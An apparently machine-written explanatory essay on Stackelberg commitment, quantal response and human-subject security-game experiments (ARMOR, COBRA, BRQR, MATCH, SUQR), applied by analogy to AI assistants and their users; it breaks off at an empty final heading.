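# AI Assistants That Commit to a Policy and People Who Do Not Respond Optimally

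## How commitment works, and what a follower's mistakes change

In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, fixes a strategy first, and the other, the follower, learns that strategy and then acts. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described markets in which one firm moves before its rivals. Researchers have since applied the model to pricing, network routing and policing, and airport police and the US Coast Guard have planned patrols with software built on it. An AI assistant fits the same outline, since its developer settles how it will behave and people then decide what to ask it, when to trust it and what to do with the answer.

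Most of the theory assumes that the follower responds optimally. According to *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010), human followers often fail to do so because they reason imperfectly and see only part of what the leader does. How much a follower's mistakes matter to the leader depends on whom they harm.

### In what sense an assistant commits

Commitment means fixing a policy before the other party acts. A developer can do this by announcing a rule, such as that the assistant will always refuse a certain kind of request. The developer can also freeze the policy before release, so that every user meets the same system whether or not anyone has described it to them. People who use an assistant every day can also learn its policy from experience, without reading about it.

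Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied a follower who estimates the leader's strategy from a limited number of past moves. The textbook Stackelberg game is the limit as that number grows to infinity. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) covers repeated games against followers who run a learning algorithm with "no swap regret", meaning that in the long run they could not have gained by consistently replacing one of their actions with another. Against such a learner, the leader does best in the long run by repeating the Stackelberg strategy in every round.

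In the textbook model, the follower knows the leader's strategy exactly and is certain that the leader will stick to it. Most assistants don't meet these conditions, though an announced rule comes closest. Medical chatbots and game-playing agents commit only in a looser sense. Their policies stay the same while people use them, but users have at best a rough idea of what those policies are. Some responses that look bad may therefore be reasonable given a user's wrong guess about the policy.

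### One game, worked through

*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), an article about the Coast Guard's software, uses a game small enough to solve by hand to explain the advantage of leading. The leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 3, 1 | 5, 0 |
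| Leader plays b | 2, 0 | 4, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose at the same time, the leader plays a, which gives it one point more than b whatever the follower does. The follower responds with c, and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to b beforehand, the follower prefers d, and the leader gets 4. The leader can get more than 4 by committing to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with set probabilities.

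Let p be the probability that the leader plays a. The follower's expected payoff is p from c and 2 − 2p from d. The follower's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff, is d when p is below 2/3 and c when p is above 2/3. While the follower plays d, the leader earns 4 + p. An and colleagues stop at p = 1/2, where the leader earns 4.5, but the leader can raise p to 2/3 and earn 4.67 if the follower still plays d. At that point the follower expects 2/3 from either action and has no reason to prefer d. If the follower picks c, the leader gets 2.67.

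Game theorists usually assume that the follower best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The leader's best commitment under these assumptions is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader. Pita and colleagues repeat the usual defence of the strong version, that the leader can often break the tie in its own favour by changing its commitment very slightly. At p = 0.66 the follower strictly prefers d, and the leader still earns 4.66.

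The tie has a general cause. As long as the follower's best response stays the same, the leader's expected payoff is a straight-line function of the leader's probabilities, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. So the leader keeps shifting probability toward one action until that action has all of it, which gives a pure strategy, or until the follower is about to switch. With more actions, the probabilities that keep the follower's response the same form a flat-sided region, and the leader's payoff is highest at one of its corners for the same reason.

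*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that, for payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the best commitment is almost certainly unique and takes one of two forms. Either it is pure and the follower has a single best response to it, or it is mixed and the follower has another, equally good response that pays the leader strictly less. So in almost every game where the leader needs to randomise, even a tiny misjudgement of the payoffs can lead the follower to choose the response that is worse for the leader. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, are an exception because a follower who is indifferent between two responses leaves the leader indifferent too.

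### Adding mistakes

The usual model of an imperfect follower is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought into game theory in 1995. A follower who expects payoff $U_i$ from action $i$ chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\lambda U_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda U_j)}$$

where the sum runs over all the follower's actions. The rationality parameter λ sets the noise. At 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ goes to infinity the follower approaches a perfect best response. In between, the odds of one action over another depend only on the payoff difference multiplied by λ, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

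The meaning of a λ value depends on the scale of the payoffs. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates from experiments with people, one of 7.6 and others between 4 and 16, for payoffs from 0 to 1. The follower's payoffs in the game above run from 0 to 2, so the same people would have a λ of about 2 to 8 there. A follower with λ = 3 is like an ordinary subject in those experiments, while one with λ = 1 is noisier than the people studied.

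At the rational optimum, p = 2/3, both actions give the follower the same payoff, so a quantal follower picks each half the time at every finite λ, however careful it is. The leader gets 3.67, one point less than planned. Lowering p slightly to break the tie barely helps. At p = 0.66, a follower with λ = 3 picks d about 51.5% of the time, and the leader gets 3.69. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Beyond Best Response* that to steer a quantal follower, the leader has to open a payoff gap of order 1/λ, which is a real concession.

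A leader who expects mistakes should choose a p short of the point where the follower is indifferent. The leader's payoff is 2 + p + 2P(d), and setting its slope in p to zero gives P(d)(1 − P(d)) = 1/(6λ). With λ = 1, the solution is p ≈ 0.23 and the leader's payoff is 3.81. With λ = 3, the solution is p ≈ 0.36 and the payoff is 4.24. The best commitment against a quantal follower is called a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. It needs no assumption about how the follower breaks ties, because the follower's choice probabilities are defined for every p and change smoothly with it.

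The table gives the leader's expected payoff for each commitment against each kind of follower. It includes the maximin strategy, which has the highest guaranteed payoff. In this game, that strategy is to always play a.

| Leader's commitment | Perfect follower, ties in leader's favour | λ = 3 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (maximin) | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.54 |
| p = 0.67 (best for a perfect follower) | 4.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
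| p = 0.36 (best for λ = 3) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| p = 0.23 (best for λ = 1) | 4.23 | 4.19 | 3.81 |

Planning for λ = 3 loses 0.31 if the follower responds optimally and gains 0.57 if the estimate is right. Misestimating λ loses less, at most 0.05 in either direction. Maximin loses most of the value of leading.

As the follower's choices become less noisy, the leader's best attainable payoff from commitment first falls and then rises. Against a follower who flips a coin (λ = 0), the leader plays a and gets 4. The best payoff falls to about 3.67 near λ = 0.7, then rises to 4.62 at λ = 50. Rahman and colleagues found the same dip in a simulated computer network that a defender protects with decoys, where a moderately noisy attacker did the most damage.

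Their larger simulations show that ties can also hurt the defender outside a toy game. On a network of 16 machines, the strong Stackelberg plan left the attacker indifferent among nine targets. The defender's planned payoff was −63.1, but the payoff against noisy attackers was about −80. Under a different scoring of the same software flaws, the gap was only half a point, so its size depends heavily on how unequal the tied outcomes are for the defender. The quantal plan did slightly worse than the standard one, by 0.12 to 0.24, against attackers who usually or always made one predictable best response. All the attackers were simulated, so these figures measure how much a wrong assumption about attackers lowers the defender's payoff, but not which assumption fits people.

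### What the leader has to know

The best commitment against a quantal follower can be hard to find. In *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020) show that the leader's payoff can have several peaks even in a tiny zero-sum game. They also prove that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with several moves, so nobody expects a method that stays fast as such games grow. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2021) let the follower err afresh at every decision, which seems right for a person in a long exchange with an assistant. In one of their examples, moving λ from 0.33 to 0.83 changes the best commitment from always playing one action to always playing the other. A leader therefore can't count on other games being as forgiving as the one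 in the table above.

Someone who distrusts every estimate of λ can use robust optimisation, which limits the loss from a set of possible deviations without predicting which will occur. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) does this by letting the follower choose any action that falls short of the best one by less than a small margin.

The leader also needs to know the follower's payoffs, and the follower's mistakes help reveal them. In the worked game at p = 1/2, a perfect follower always plays d, which shows only that d is better. A follower with λ = 3 plays d about 82% of the time, and that frequency measures how much better d is. Wu and colleagues proved that if the leader has m actions and can see the follower's choice probabilities, responses to m suitably different strategies are enough to recover every payoff difference that affects the follower's behaviour. If the leader sees only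 single choices, the number of observations needed grows roughly with the product of the two players' numbers of actions. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers could need exponentially many observations. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) extends the idea to interactions with many steps.

Wu and colleagues treat λ as known, and their method depends heavily on this assumption. If a follower plays d 82% of the time, the payoff difference could be 0.5 with λ = 3 or 1.5 with λ = 1. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Their experiments also used artificial games and simulated followers, so we don't yet know how well the method works on real people.

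### When a mistake helps the leader and when it hurts

For a fixed commitment by the leader, L(j) and F(j) are the leader's and follower's expected payoffs when the follower plays action j, and j* is the follower's best response. A mistake is any action j with F(j) < F(j*).

In a zero-sum game, the leader's payoff L(j) equals −F(j), where F(j) is the follower's payoff from action j. If the follower mistakenly plays j instead of the best response j*, then F(j) < F(j*), so L(j) > L(j*) and the leader is better off.

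In a common-payoff game, both sides receive the same payoff, so L(j) = F(j) for every action j. If the follower mistakenly plays j instead of its best response j*, then L(j) = F(j) < F(j*) = L(j*), and the leader loses exactly as much as the follower.

If the follower errs only some of the time, the leader's expected payoff is an average over such outcomes, so both results also hold for quantal response and any other pattern of error, including systematic bias. Ties between the follower's best responses do not matter in either kind of game, because each tied response gives the leader the same payoff.

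No such rule exists for games in between, because a follower's mistake can hurt or help the leader in the same game, depending on the commitment. In the worked game, the best response at p = 1/2 is d and the leader expects 4.5; a follower who plays c by mistake cuts that to 2.5. At p = 0.9, the best response is c and the leader expects 2.9; a follower who plays d by mistake raises that to 4.9.

Muthukumar and Sahai give the zero-sum half of the rule for a follower who errs because they have seen too few of the leader's moves. In their zero-sum example, the Stackelberg commitment is worth 0.5 to the leader against a fully informed follower and 0.75 against one who has seen a single move. In another example, which is not zero-sum, the commitment leaves the follower exactly indifferent between responses. Its value falls from 0.5 to 0 for any odd number of observations, because the follower's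 estimate falls on the wrong side of the point of indifference half the time.

Quantal response also limits how much payoff a follower's mistakes can lose. The probabilities P(i) maximise λ times the expected payoff plus the entropy of the choice. Entropy measures randomness and lies between 0 and ln n for n actions. A perfect response would make this sum at least λ times the best payoff, so the quantal follower's expected payoff can fall short of the best by at most (ln n)/λ, which is 0.23 for two actions and λ = 3. In a common-payoff game, the same limit applies to the leader's loss.

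Outside common-payoff games, the ceiling limits only the follower's losses. At p = 2/3 in the worked game, the follower loses nothing by choosing c, but the leader loses two points. The leader does worse in an example from Wu and colleagues, where one of the follower's actions always gives the follower 1 and the other always gives 0.9. A leader who expects perfect play picks the row that gives the leader 1.1 after the better response and −99 after the worse one. With λ = 7.6, the follower chooses the worse response about 32% of the time, and the leader averages about −31. The other row gives the leader 0.9 after the better response and 100 after the worse one, and would have averaged about +32. Planning for a perfect follower goes most wrong where a mistake barely lowers the follower's payoff but greatly lowers the leader's.

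Whether the rule applies depends on the real payoffs, not on whether someone is called an opponent or a partner. An and colleagues note that a terrorist might count the publicity of a failed attack as a gain, in which case the defender's game is not zero-sum and an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. An assistant's payoffs can likewise differ from its user's, for example if the developer rewards long conversations and the user wants a quick answer. A person who follows advice only some of the time may be making a mistake, or may know something that the assistant does not. In the second case, ignoring the advice is not a mistake, so the rule does not apply.

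The rule also assumes that the leader doesn't adjust the commitment to fit the expected mistakes. Adjusting it against an opponent gives up some of the zero-sum protection. Milec and colleagues tried this in a version of Goofspiel, a bidding card game, with almost 100 million possible histories. Against noisy opponents, a strategy tuned to them won 2.41 points more than the value of the game, while near-equilibrium play won 1.19 more. But a perfect opponent could take 3.85 points from the tuned strategy and only 0.12 from the near-equilibrium one.

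In a common-payoff game, adjusting for a follower's mistakes means choosing a policy that loses little when the follower replies wrongly. If the follower never makes mistakes, the leader can play its part of the best cell in the table, with no randomising. Suppose that policy gives both sides 10 after the right reply and 0 after the wrong one, while a second policy gives them 9 and 8. If the follower replies wrongly at the same rate under both policies, and that rate is more than one in nine, the leader should commit to the second policy.

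## Patrol strategies tested on human players

In August 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule part of its security. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes how ARMOR randomises the checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. The airport has too few officers to guard everything, and anyone who watched a fixed routine for long enough could learn where the gaps are. ARMOR's random schedule is a mixed strategy, so an observer can learn how often a terminal is guarded but not where the dogs will be on a particular day. Staff can override the schedule when local conditions require it.

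ARMOR's solver, DOBSS, computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which assumes that the attacker always best-responds. It can handle several types of attacker who value the targets differently, as long as the police can assign each type a probability. It does not account for an attacker who picks a second-best target or misjudges how often a terminal is guarded. The US Federal Air Marshals Service adopted the same kind of scheduling in October 2009.

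Researchers, most of them at the University of Southern California, paid students and online workers to play the attacker in a small model of the airport, because nobody can run trials with real attackers.

### Eight doors and three guards

In 2010 Pita and colleagues published the first large experiment, in which 218 engineering students played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, one for each airport terminal, and the student chose one door to rob. Each door had a reward and a penalty for each side, on a scale from −10 to 10 similar to the one used for the airport. If the door was unguarded, the student got the reward and the defender got the penalty, and if a pirate was there, the reverse happened. Each point was worth 15 cents.

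The students played under four levels of observation. Some saw nothing of the guards' past behaviour, some saw 5 or 20 past rounds, and some saw the exact probability that each door was guarded. There were also four sets of payoffs, one of them zero-sum. Pita and colleagues designed the other three so that a tiny departure from the predicted choice could greatly reduce the defender's payoff, and the first set was the harshest.

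The table shows the rational-attacker plan for that first set. The defender's figures and the guarding probabilities come from the 2010 article, and the player's expected payoffs follow from them.

| Door | Player's reward / penalty | Chance door is guarded | Player expects | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −2 | 0% | 1.0 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 9 / −4 | 58% | about 1.4 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 5 / −3 | 45% | about 1.4 | 0.36 |
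| 4 | 6 / −3 | 51% | about 1.4 | −1.38 |
| 5 | 7 / −3 | 56% | about 1.4 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 1 / −2 | 0% | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 10 / −4 | 61% | about 1.4 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 3 / −3 | 27% | about 1.4 | −4.57 |

Six doors give the player the same expected payoff, apart from rounding. The plan is based on the player choosing door 7, the tied door that is best for the defender. Of the 40 students who saw these exact probabilities, 5 chose it. The defender averaged −2.19 instead of the 0.39 expected under the plan. For the average to be that low, at least 12 of the 40 must have chosen door 1 or door 8. Door 8 is one of the tied doors, so choosing it is not a mistake. Door 1 is never guarded, so a player who chooses it is certain to get one point. That is worth about six cents less to the player than the best gamble, but the defender loses five points.

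Pita and colleagues also tested two crude baselines, a uniform strategy that guards every door equally often and a maximin strategy that ignores the attacker's preferences. In this game maximin keeps the defender's expected loss between 1 and 1.63 whichever door the player picks, so the theoretically optimal plan did worse against people than maximin. With uniform guarding, the defender would have lost about 2.5 points against a player who best-responded, only slightly more than the optimal plan lost against real students.

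In the third set of payoffs, by contrast, players' wrong choices hurt the defender least. There, with full information, the rational-attacker plan beat both baselines and every other strategy in the main experiment by a statistically significant margin. In the zero-sum set, the plan was identical to maximin, and players' errors could only help the defender. So how well the plan did against people depended mostly on how much the defender lost when a player chose the wrong door.

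### Preparing for near-best choices and blurred odds

Pita and colleagues proposed an alternative, COBRA, which changes two assumptions. The first change is a margin of error, ε. The planner assumes that the attacker may choose any door whose value is within ε of the best door's, and picks the guarding probabilities that give the defender the highest payoff in the worst of those cases. With ε set at 2.5 points, three or four of the eight doors usually fell inside the margin. At ε = 0, COBRA gives the same plan as the rational-attacker solver, and at a large enough ε it becomes maximin.

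The second change concerns what the attacker believes. Psychologists have found that people who know nothing about a set of possible events tend to treat them as equally likely, and that they move away from this starting point slowly as evidence comes in. COBRA represents this "anchoring" with a weight α:

$$\text{perceived probability} = \alpha \times \text{equal probability} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{true probability}$$

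Three guards spread evenly over eight doors would cover each door 37.5% of the time. With α = 0.37, a door guarded 61% of the time seems to the attacker to be guarded about 52% of the time. The planner uses these perceived probabilities to work out which doors seem attractive, then computes the defender's payoff from the true probabilities.

Anchoring mattered most when the students had not observed the guards at all. At α = 1, the planner assumes that students believe the guards are spread evenly and so choose the most valuable doors. In three of the four payoff sets, COBRA always guarded three tempting doors and left the others open or nearly open. In the second set, this raised the defender's average from −1.46 with α = 0 to 0.7. The approach works only on people who can't watch the guards first, because such predictable plans did badly when students knew the probabilities.

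A version with α fixed at its five-observation value did unexpectedly well against students who knew the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues had included it as a comparison that should do poorly, because they expected α = 0 to be right for students who had no need to guess. In the first payoff set, the fixed version scored −0.33 with full information, against −2.19 for the rational-attacker plan. With the first two sets pooled, it beat every other strategy at 5 observations, at 20 and with full information. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reason about strategies that spread the guards in a complicated way. A moderate α makes the plan simpler, and players then more often choose the doors the plan was designed for.

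That explanation came after the results, as did some of the best settings. In the third payoff set, where COBRA had lost to the rational-attacker plan, a new version with α = 0.5 scored −1.35 with 40 new students, against −1.5 for that plan. The experiment provides strong evidence that the rational-attacker assumption can fail badly, but weaker evidence for any particular value of α.

### Noise in place of a cutoff

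COBRA treats a door just inside the margin as a serious threat but ignores one just outside it. Quantal response, in which people choose better options more often but not always, has no such cutoff. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) presents a planner based on quantal response, named BRQR for "best response to quantal response". The model treats only the attacker's choices as noisy, because the defender uses a computer.

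The planner needs a value for λ, the rationality parameter. Yang and colleagues took the choices that the students had made in the COBRA experiment and looked for the λ under which those choices were most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. If $N_i$ of the $N$ players attacked door $i$, whose expected payoff was $U_i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\lambda \sum_i N_i U_i - N \log \sum_i e^{\lambda U_i}$$

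This function has a single peak, so the estimate, 0.76, is easy to find. At that value, an extra point of expected payoff makes a door about 2.1 times as likely to be attacked. Finding the defender's best plan is harder because the defender's payoff can have many local peaks, so the program restarts its search from 300 random points.

The fullest test appears in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013). To check how varied the earlier games had been, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of payoffs and sorted them into four clusters by features such as how far the two sides' interests conflicted. The three COBRA sets that were not zero-sum all fell into the same cluster. Yang and colleagues added one new set from each cluster, for a total of seven, and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical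 Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Players attacked gates instead of the doors in the earlier games. At least 80 people played each game, and nobody learned the outcomes until the end.

A preliminary round with other online players had given a lower λ of 0.55, so the main test included a plan for each value. Both plans beat maximin in all seven payoff sets, beat the rational-attacker plan in six, and beat COBRA in five, with no significant difference in the rest. COBRA's cutoff left one gate underprotected. The gate had a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10 for the attacker, which put it outside COBRA's margin, and COBRA guarded it no more than 5% of the time. About a tenth of the players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack succeeded.

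Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains. Plans based on it did poorly when they assumed that the attacker would take the single gate with the highest "prospect". With the standard parameter values, such a plan did worse than the quantal plans in all seven sets. The more realistic account of how people see risk helped little because the plan still assumed that everyone would choose the same gate.

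Quantal response did not account for the players' preference for the least guarded gate. When Yang and colleagues gave that gate extra weight in the model, the resulting plan beat ordinary BRQR in two of four new payoff sets. In both, BRQR had left its least guarded gate exposed to a large loss, and more than 10% of players chose that gate.

BRQR also depends on having a good λ, and λ changes with the circumstances. Pita, Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Toward Addressing Human Behavior with Observational Uncertainty in Security Games*, showed players only five past rounds. Their estimates of λ fell to between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on how much anchoring they assumed. In one payoff set, the plan for λ = 0.12 guarded a valuable gate 15% of the time, compared with 44% for the λ = 0.76 plan. The lower coverage made the gate the best choice for a rational attacker, and 9 of 18 players chose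 it. The study was small and the differences between strategies weren't statistically significant, but a planner who expects near-random attackers leaves openings that even a moderately careful attacker can find.

### Limiting the loss without predicting the choice

Real security agencies have little data on attackers, which makes λ hard to estimate. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed MATCH, a robust optimisation method that does not model the attacker's choices. If the attacker deviates from the optimal choice, MATCH limits the defender's resulting loss in proportion to what the attacker loses by deviating.

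As before, L(j) and F(j) are the leader's and follower's expected payoffs, here for an attack on gate j, and j* is the best response. MATCH looks for the plan with the highest payoff γ that the defender can count on from a best response, so γ is at most L(j*). The plan must also satisfy, for every other gate that isn't guarded all the time,

$$\gamma - L(j) \le \beta\,\bigl(F(j^*) - F(j)\bigr)$$

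The left side is what the defender loses if the attacker picks j, and the bracket on the right is what the attacker loses by doing so. With β = 1, the defender loses at most as much as the attacker, and with β = 2, at most twice as much. As β grows, the plan approaches the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, while β = 0 gives the same guarantee as maximin.

In the students' game, door 8 was tied with door 7, so a player who chose it lost nothing, while the defender lost almost five points. This violates MATCH's constraint for every value of β. A player who chose door 1 lost about 0.4 of a point and the defender lost more than five, which violates the constraint at β = 1. MATCH would have to move guards toward both doors until the defender's loss at each was at most β times the player's. Unlike COBRA, MATCH has no cutoff beyond which it ignores a door, and it runs far faster than BRQR.

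Pita and colleagues tested MATCH on a much larger scale than any earlier test, with 363 online players, 8,823 games and 104 sets of payoffs. Four sets came from the BRQR experiments. MATCH won in two of them and neither plan won in the other two, although no gate's probability differed by more than 12.6 percentage points between the plans. Pita and colleagues chose the other 100 sets from 1,000 generated ones, to range from games where the two plans are nearly the same to games where they differ greatly. They kept β at 1 throughout and set λ to 0.75.

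MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42 of those 100 sets and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. Some of BRQR's six wins may be luck, since 100 comparisons between equally good plans would produce two or three significant wins for each side by chance.

Pita and colleagues then tested whether quantal response described the players by comparing the predicted distribution of attacks with the actual one. They could reject the model in 83 of the 100 sets. In the 17 sets where they could not reject it, BRQR won 3, MATCH won 2 and 12 were undecided. BRQR therefore did about as well as MATCH when the model was roughly correct, but not clearly better.

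To test whether a wrong λ explained MATCH's earlier wins, Pita and colleagues re-estimated λ separately for 15 sets, using the choices people had already made in each. The new values ranged from 0.01, which is nearly random choice, to 1.39. With 41 new players, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 sets and lost none, and the test rejected the refitted model in all 15. These sets all came from the 42 that MATCH had won the first time, so the 8 to 0 score is weak evidence about games in general. The poor fit is more informative, because if no value of λ reproduces people's choices, the problem must lie in the quantity the model assumes they are noisily maximising.

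### What the players were weighing

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, took up that possibility in 2013. They kept the noise of quantal response and replaced the expected payoff with a "subjective utility". For gate t, guarded with probability $x_t$ and carrying a reward $R_t$ and a penalty $P_t$ for the attacker, the formula is

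$$\hat U_t = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t$$

The model is called subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to ten earlier games with 33 players and got −9.85 for the guarding probability, 0.37 for the reward and 0.15 for the penalty. They fixed λ at 1, because the weights already set the amount of noise.

An expected payoff multiplies each outcome by its probability, while SUQR takes a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the chance that the gate is guarded. Suppose one gate offers a reward of 10 and a penalty of 5 and is guarded 60% of the time, while another offers a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3 and is guarded 20% of the time. Both are worth 1 point on average, so ordinary quantal response makes them equally likely to be chosen at any λ. SUQR makes the lightly guarded gate about 3.6 times as likely as the other. Yang and colleagues had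 noticed that players favored the least guarded gate, and SUQR extends this preference for lighter guarding to all the gates.

SUQR is an odd description of gambling, since it assumes that a guard deters the attacker by the same amount whether the penalty is 1 or 10. But it predicted people's choices much better than ordinary quantal response did. On the 100 payoff sets from the MATCH experiment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the actual choices were compatible with SUQR in 51% of cases and with quantal response at λ = 0.76 in 8%. Adding the defender's reward and penalty to the SUQR formula lowered its figure to 44%, so even the best version failed in about half of the games.

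SUQR can also overestimate how strongly unguarded doors attract people. With the published payoffs and guarding probabilities for the students' first game, ordinary quantal response at λ = 0.76 predicts that the rational-attacker plan would average about −1.4, and SUQR with the weights above predicts about −2.8. Against the students, the plan averaged −2.19. Unguarded doors do attract people, but SUQR predicts that about 86% of players would choose the two doors with no guard and only about 2% would choose the well-guarded door 7, which 5 of the 40 students chose.

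Nguyen and colleagues ran 11,102 games with 547 people to test whether better prediction leads to better plans for a defender. The table gives the number of payoff sets, out of 22, in which one plan did significantly better.

| Players and game | SUQR plan better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
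| Online workers, 24 gates, weights from the 8-gate game | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, weights fitted again | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were current or former members of an elite unit of Israel's Intelligence Corps, and 27 of them played each game. They were somewhat better attackers than the online workers, but still far from perfect. Their λ under the ordinary quantal model was 0.91, against 0.77 for the workers in the same games, and they earned more in 34 of 44 games. Against the experts, the plan built for a rational attacker did worse than the SUQR plan in all 22 payoff sets, significantly so in 19. Even people trained to think about security therefore did not fit ARMOR's assumption of a rational attacker, at least in a game where they could lose only points.

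SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank with the experts. Its three weights had been fitted to online workers' choices, and refitting them to the experts' choices made all three larger but kept their order of importance. Nguyen and colleagues had too few experts to test a plan with the new weights, but they could test refitted weights in the larger game, where nine guards protected 24 gates. In that game, plans using the old weights won 8 to 3, and plans using weights refitted to 388 choices won 11 to 1. A behaviour model can therefore carry over to new people and a bigger game with some loss, and a modest amount of new data recovers much of that loss.

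### Why the verdict changed twice

In three years, a behaviour model (BRQR) outperformed COBRA, a robust optimisation method (MATCH) outperformed BRQR, and another behaviour model (SUQR) outperformed MATCH. Each winner fixed a particular fault in the method before it, so the results make more sense as a series of repairs than as a contest between two philosophies.

BRQR improved on COBRA by removing the cutoff, so that it assigned every gate some chance of attack. MATCH had no cutoff either, so this gave BRQR no advantage over it, and BRQR's model of what attackers want was still faulty. BRQR lightly guarded the gates that it predicted few people would attack, and its losses were heavy when many did. MATCH made no such prediction, so it avoided this error. SUQR later corrected much of the error in BRQR's prediction, which made the prediction worth using.

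A comparison by Nguyen and colleagues supports this reading. They used the subjective utility to measure the attacker's loss in MATCH's constraint, and the revised MATCH beat the original in 11 payoff sets and lost in 3. They also used SUQR to choose β, which Pita and colleagues had left at 1 without tuning. With both changes, MATCH lost to the SUQR plan in only 5 sets and won in 3, with no clear difference in the remaining 14. Most of SUQR's advantage therefore came from knowing what the players cared about, and a robust planner could use that knowledge too. However, the robust method now relied on a behaviour model for two of its inputs, when its original attraction was that it didn't need one.

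There are reasons for some caution about the scores. Milind Tambe, who led much of this research, co-authored all these studies, and each new method won in the paper that introduced it. Nguyen and colleagues selected payoff sets in which the competing plans differed, so their counts overstate how often the choice of method would matter in an ordinary game. The margins were also often small. In the eight-gate game against online workers, the SUQR plan had the higher average in 16 of 22 sets, but in 8 of those the gap was at most 0.4 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

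The evidence that the rational-attacker plan performs poorly is stronger. In most of the payoff sets that were not zero-sum, it did worse than at least one behavioural or robust alternative when tested on students, online workers and intelligence experts. A defender with no data on attackers has good reason to prefer MATCH to that plan. If data on a few hundred relevant choices are available, there is good reason to fit a model, provided it doesn't assume that people calculate expected payoffs.

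### MATCH between partners

MATCH is designed to protect against another player's errors without predicting them, which would be useful to an assistant whose user may respond badly. In a common-payoff game, however, it provides no such protection when β is 1 or more. Pita and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their constraint in a few lines.

When both sides receive the same payoff, L(j) = F(j) for every response j. The planned payoff γ is at most L(j*), which equals F(j*), so the leader's loss from a mistake, γ − L(j), is at most the follower's own loss, F(j*) − F(j). Because j* is the best response, the follower's loss can't be negative, and multiplying it by a β of 1 or more can't make it smaller. The constraint therefore holds for every plan and every mistake, and MATCH returns the plan for a perfect follower.

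MATCH's constraint also has no effect in a zero-sum game, because an attacker's mistake raises the defender's payoff and leaves no loss to limit. The constraint matters when the players' payoffs are neither opposed nor identical, and an error can lower the follower's payoff a little and the leader's a lot. A guarantee that the leader will not lose more than the follower is useful against an opponent. But when partners have the same payoffs, it holds for any policy, including one under which a single misunderstanding ruins both.

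Take the choice from the previous section between a policy that gives both sides 10 after the right reply and 0 after the wrong one, and a policy that gives them 9 and 8. MATCH with β = 1 picks the first, however often the follower errs. Lowering β below 1 does restore some protection. The constraint can then be rewritten as

$$\gamma \le \beta\,L(j^*) + (1-\beta)\,L(j)$$

for every j. The right side is the average payoff with a follower who gives the best reply with probability β and reply j otherwise. MATCH therefore plans for a partner who makes the worst possible mistake with probability 1 − β. In the example it switches to the safer policy once β falls below 8/9, which is the same as an error rate above one in nine. That may be a sensible way to plan, but β has become a guess about how often the partner errs, which is the kind of estimate that MATCH was meant to avoid.

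At the settings used in the experiments, COBRA and BRQR would also choose the risky policy. The wrong reply loses the follower 10 points, far outside COBRA's margin of 2.5, and quantal response with λ = 0.76 gives it a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Both methods rely on the follower's own loss to keep serious mistakes rare. But a large shared loss doesn't prevent a mistake if the user misreads an answer or doesn't know what is at stake. Players were drawn to lightly guarded gates, a tendency SUQR captured, which suggests that even people who can see all the numbers don't reliably choose based on expected loss.

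None of these experiments tested partners. In a security game, a guard at the attacked target by definition helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so their payoffs can't be identical. When Pita and colleagues generated the games for MATCH, they set the correlation between the two sides' payoffs between −0.9 and 0, leaving out positive values, which they considered senseless between adversaries. Nguyen and colleagues used −1 to 0. A person and an assistant trying to help them would normally have positively correlated payoffs, and MATCH's 42 wins are not evidence that it would work in that case.

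## Quantal response in Boston harbour

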